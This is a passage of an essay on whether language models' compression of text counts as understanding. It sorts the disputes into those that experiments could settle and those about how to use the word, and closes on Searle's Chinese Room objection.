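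Experiments can settle several of these disputes. Tests of transfer, like those on simulated orbits, address whether a predictor's short code relies on the structure of the world or only on the notation. Experiments could also show how few examples the octopus would need, and whether people who can explain something cope better with unfamiliar cases than people with equally good records who can't. The correlation between language models' compression and their test scores is evidence about ability, though it does not show how the models achieve it.

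Other disputes are mostly about how to use the word "understanding". Everyone agrees that a zip program finds repeated strings without any knowledge of what the text is about, and it makes little difference whether we call that very shallow understanding or none. Similarly, two people can agree on everything Kepler and Newton could each predict and explain, but disagree about whether Kepler understood the planets or only Newton did.

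Searle's objection fits neither group. He held that a mind's thoughts are about things, and that following rules for symbols can never produce such thoughts by itself. Even without the word "understanding," we could ask whether the symbols in the room mean anything to the room. A record compression score would not answer that question, because Searle already grants that the rule book works perfectly.
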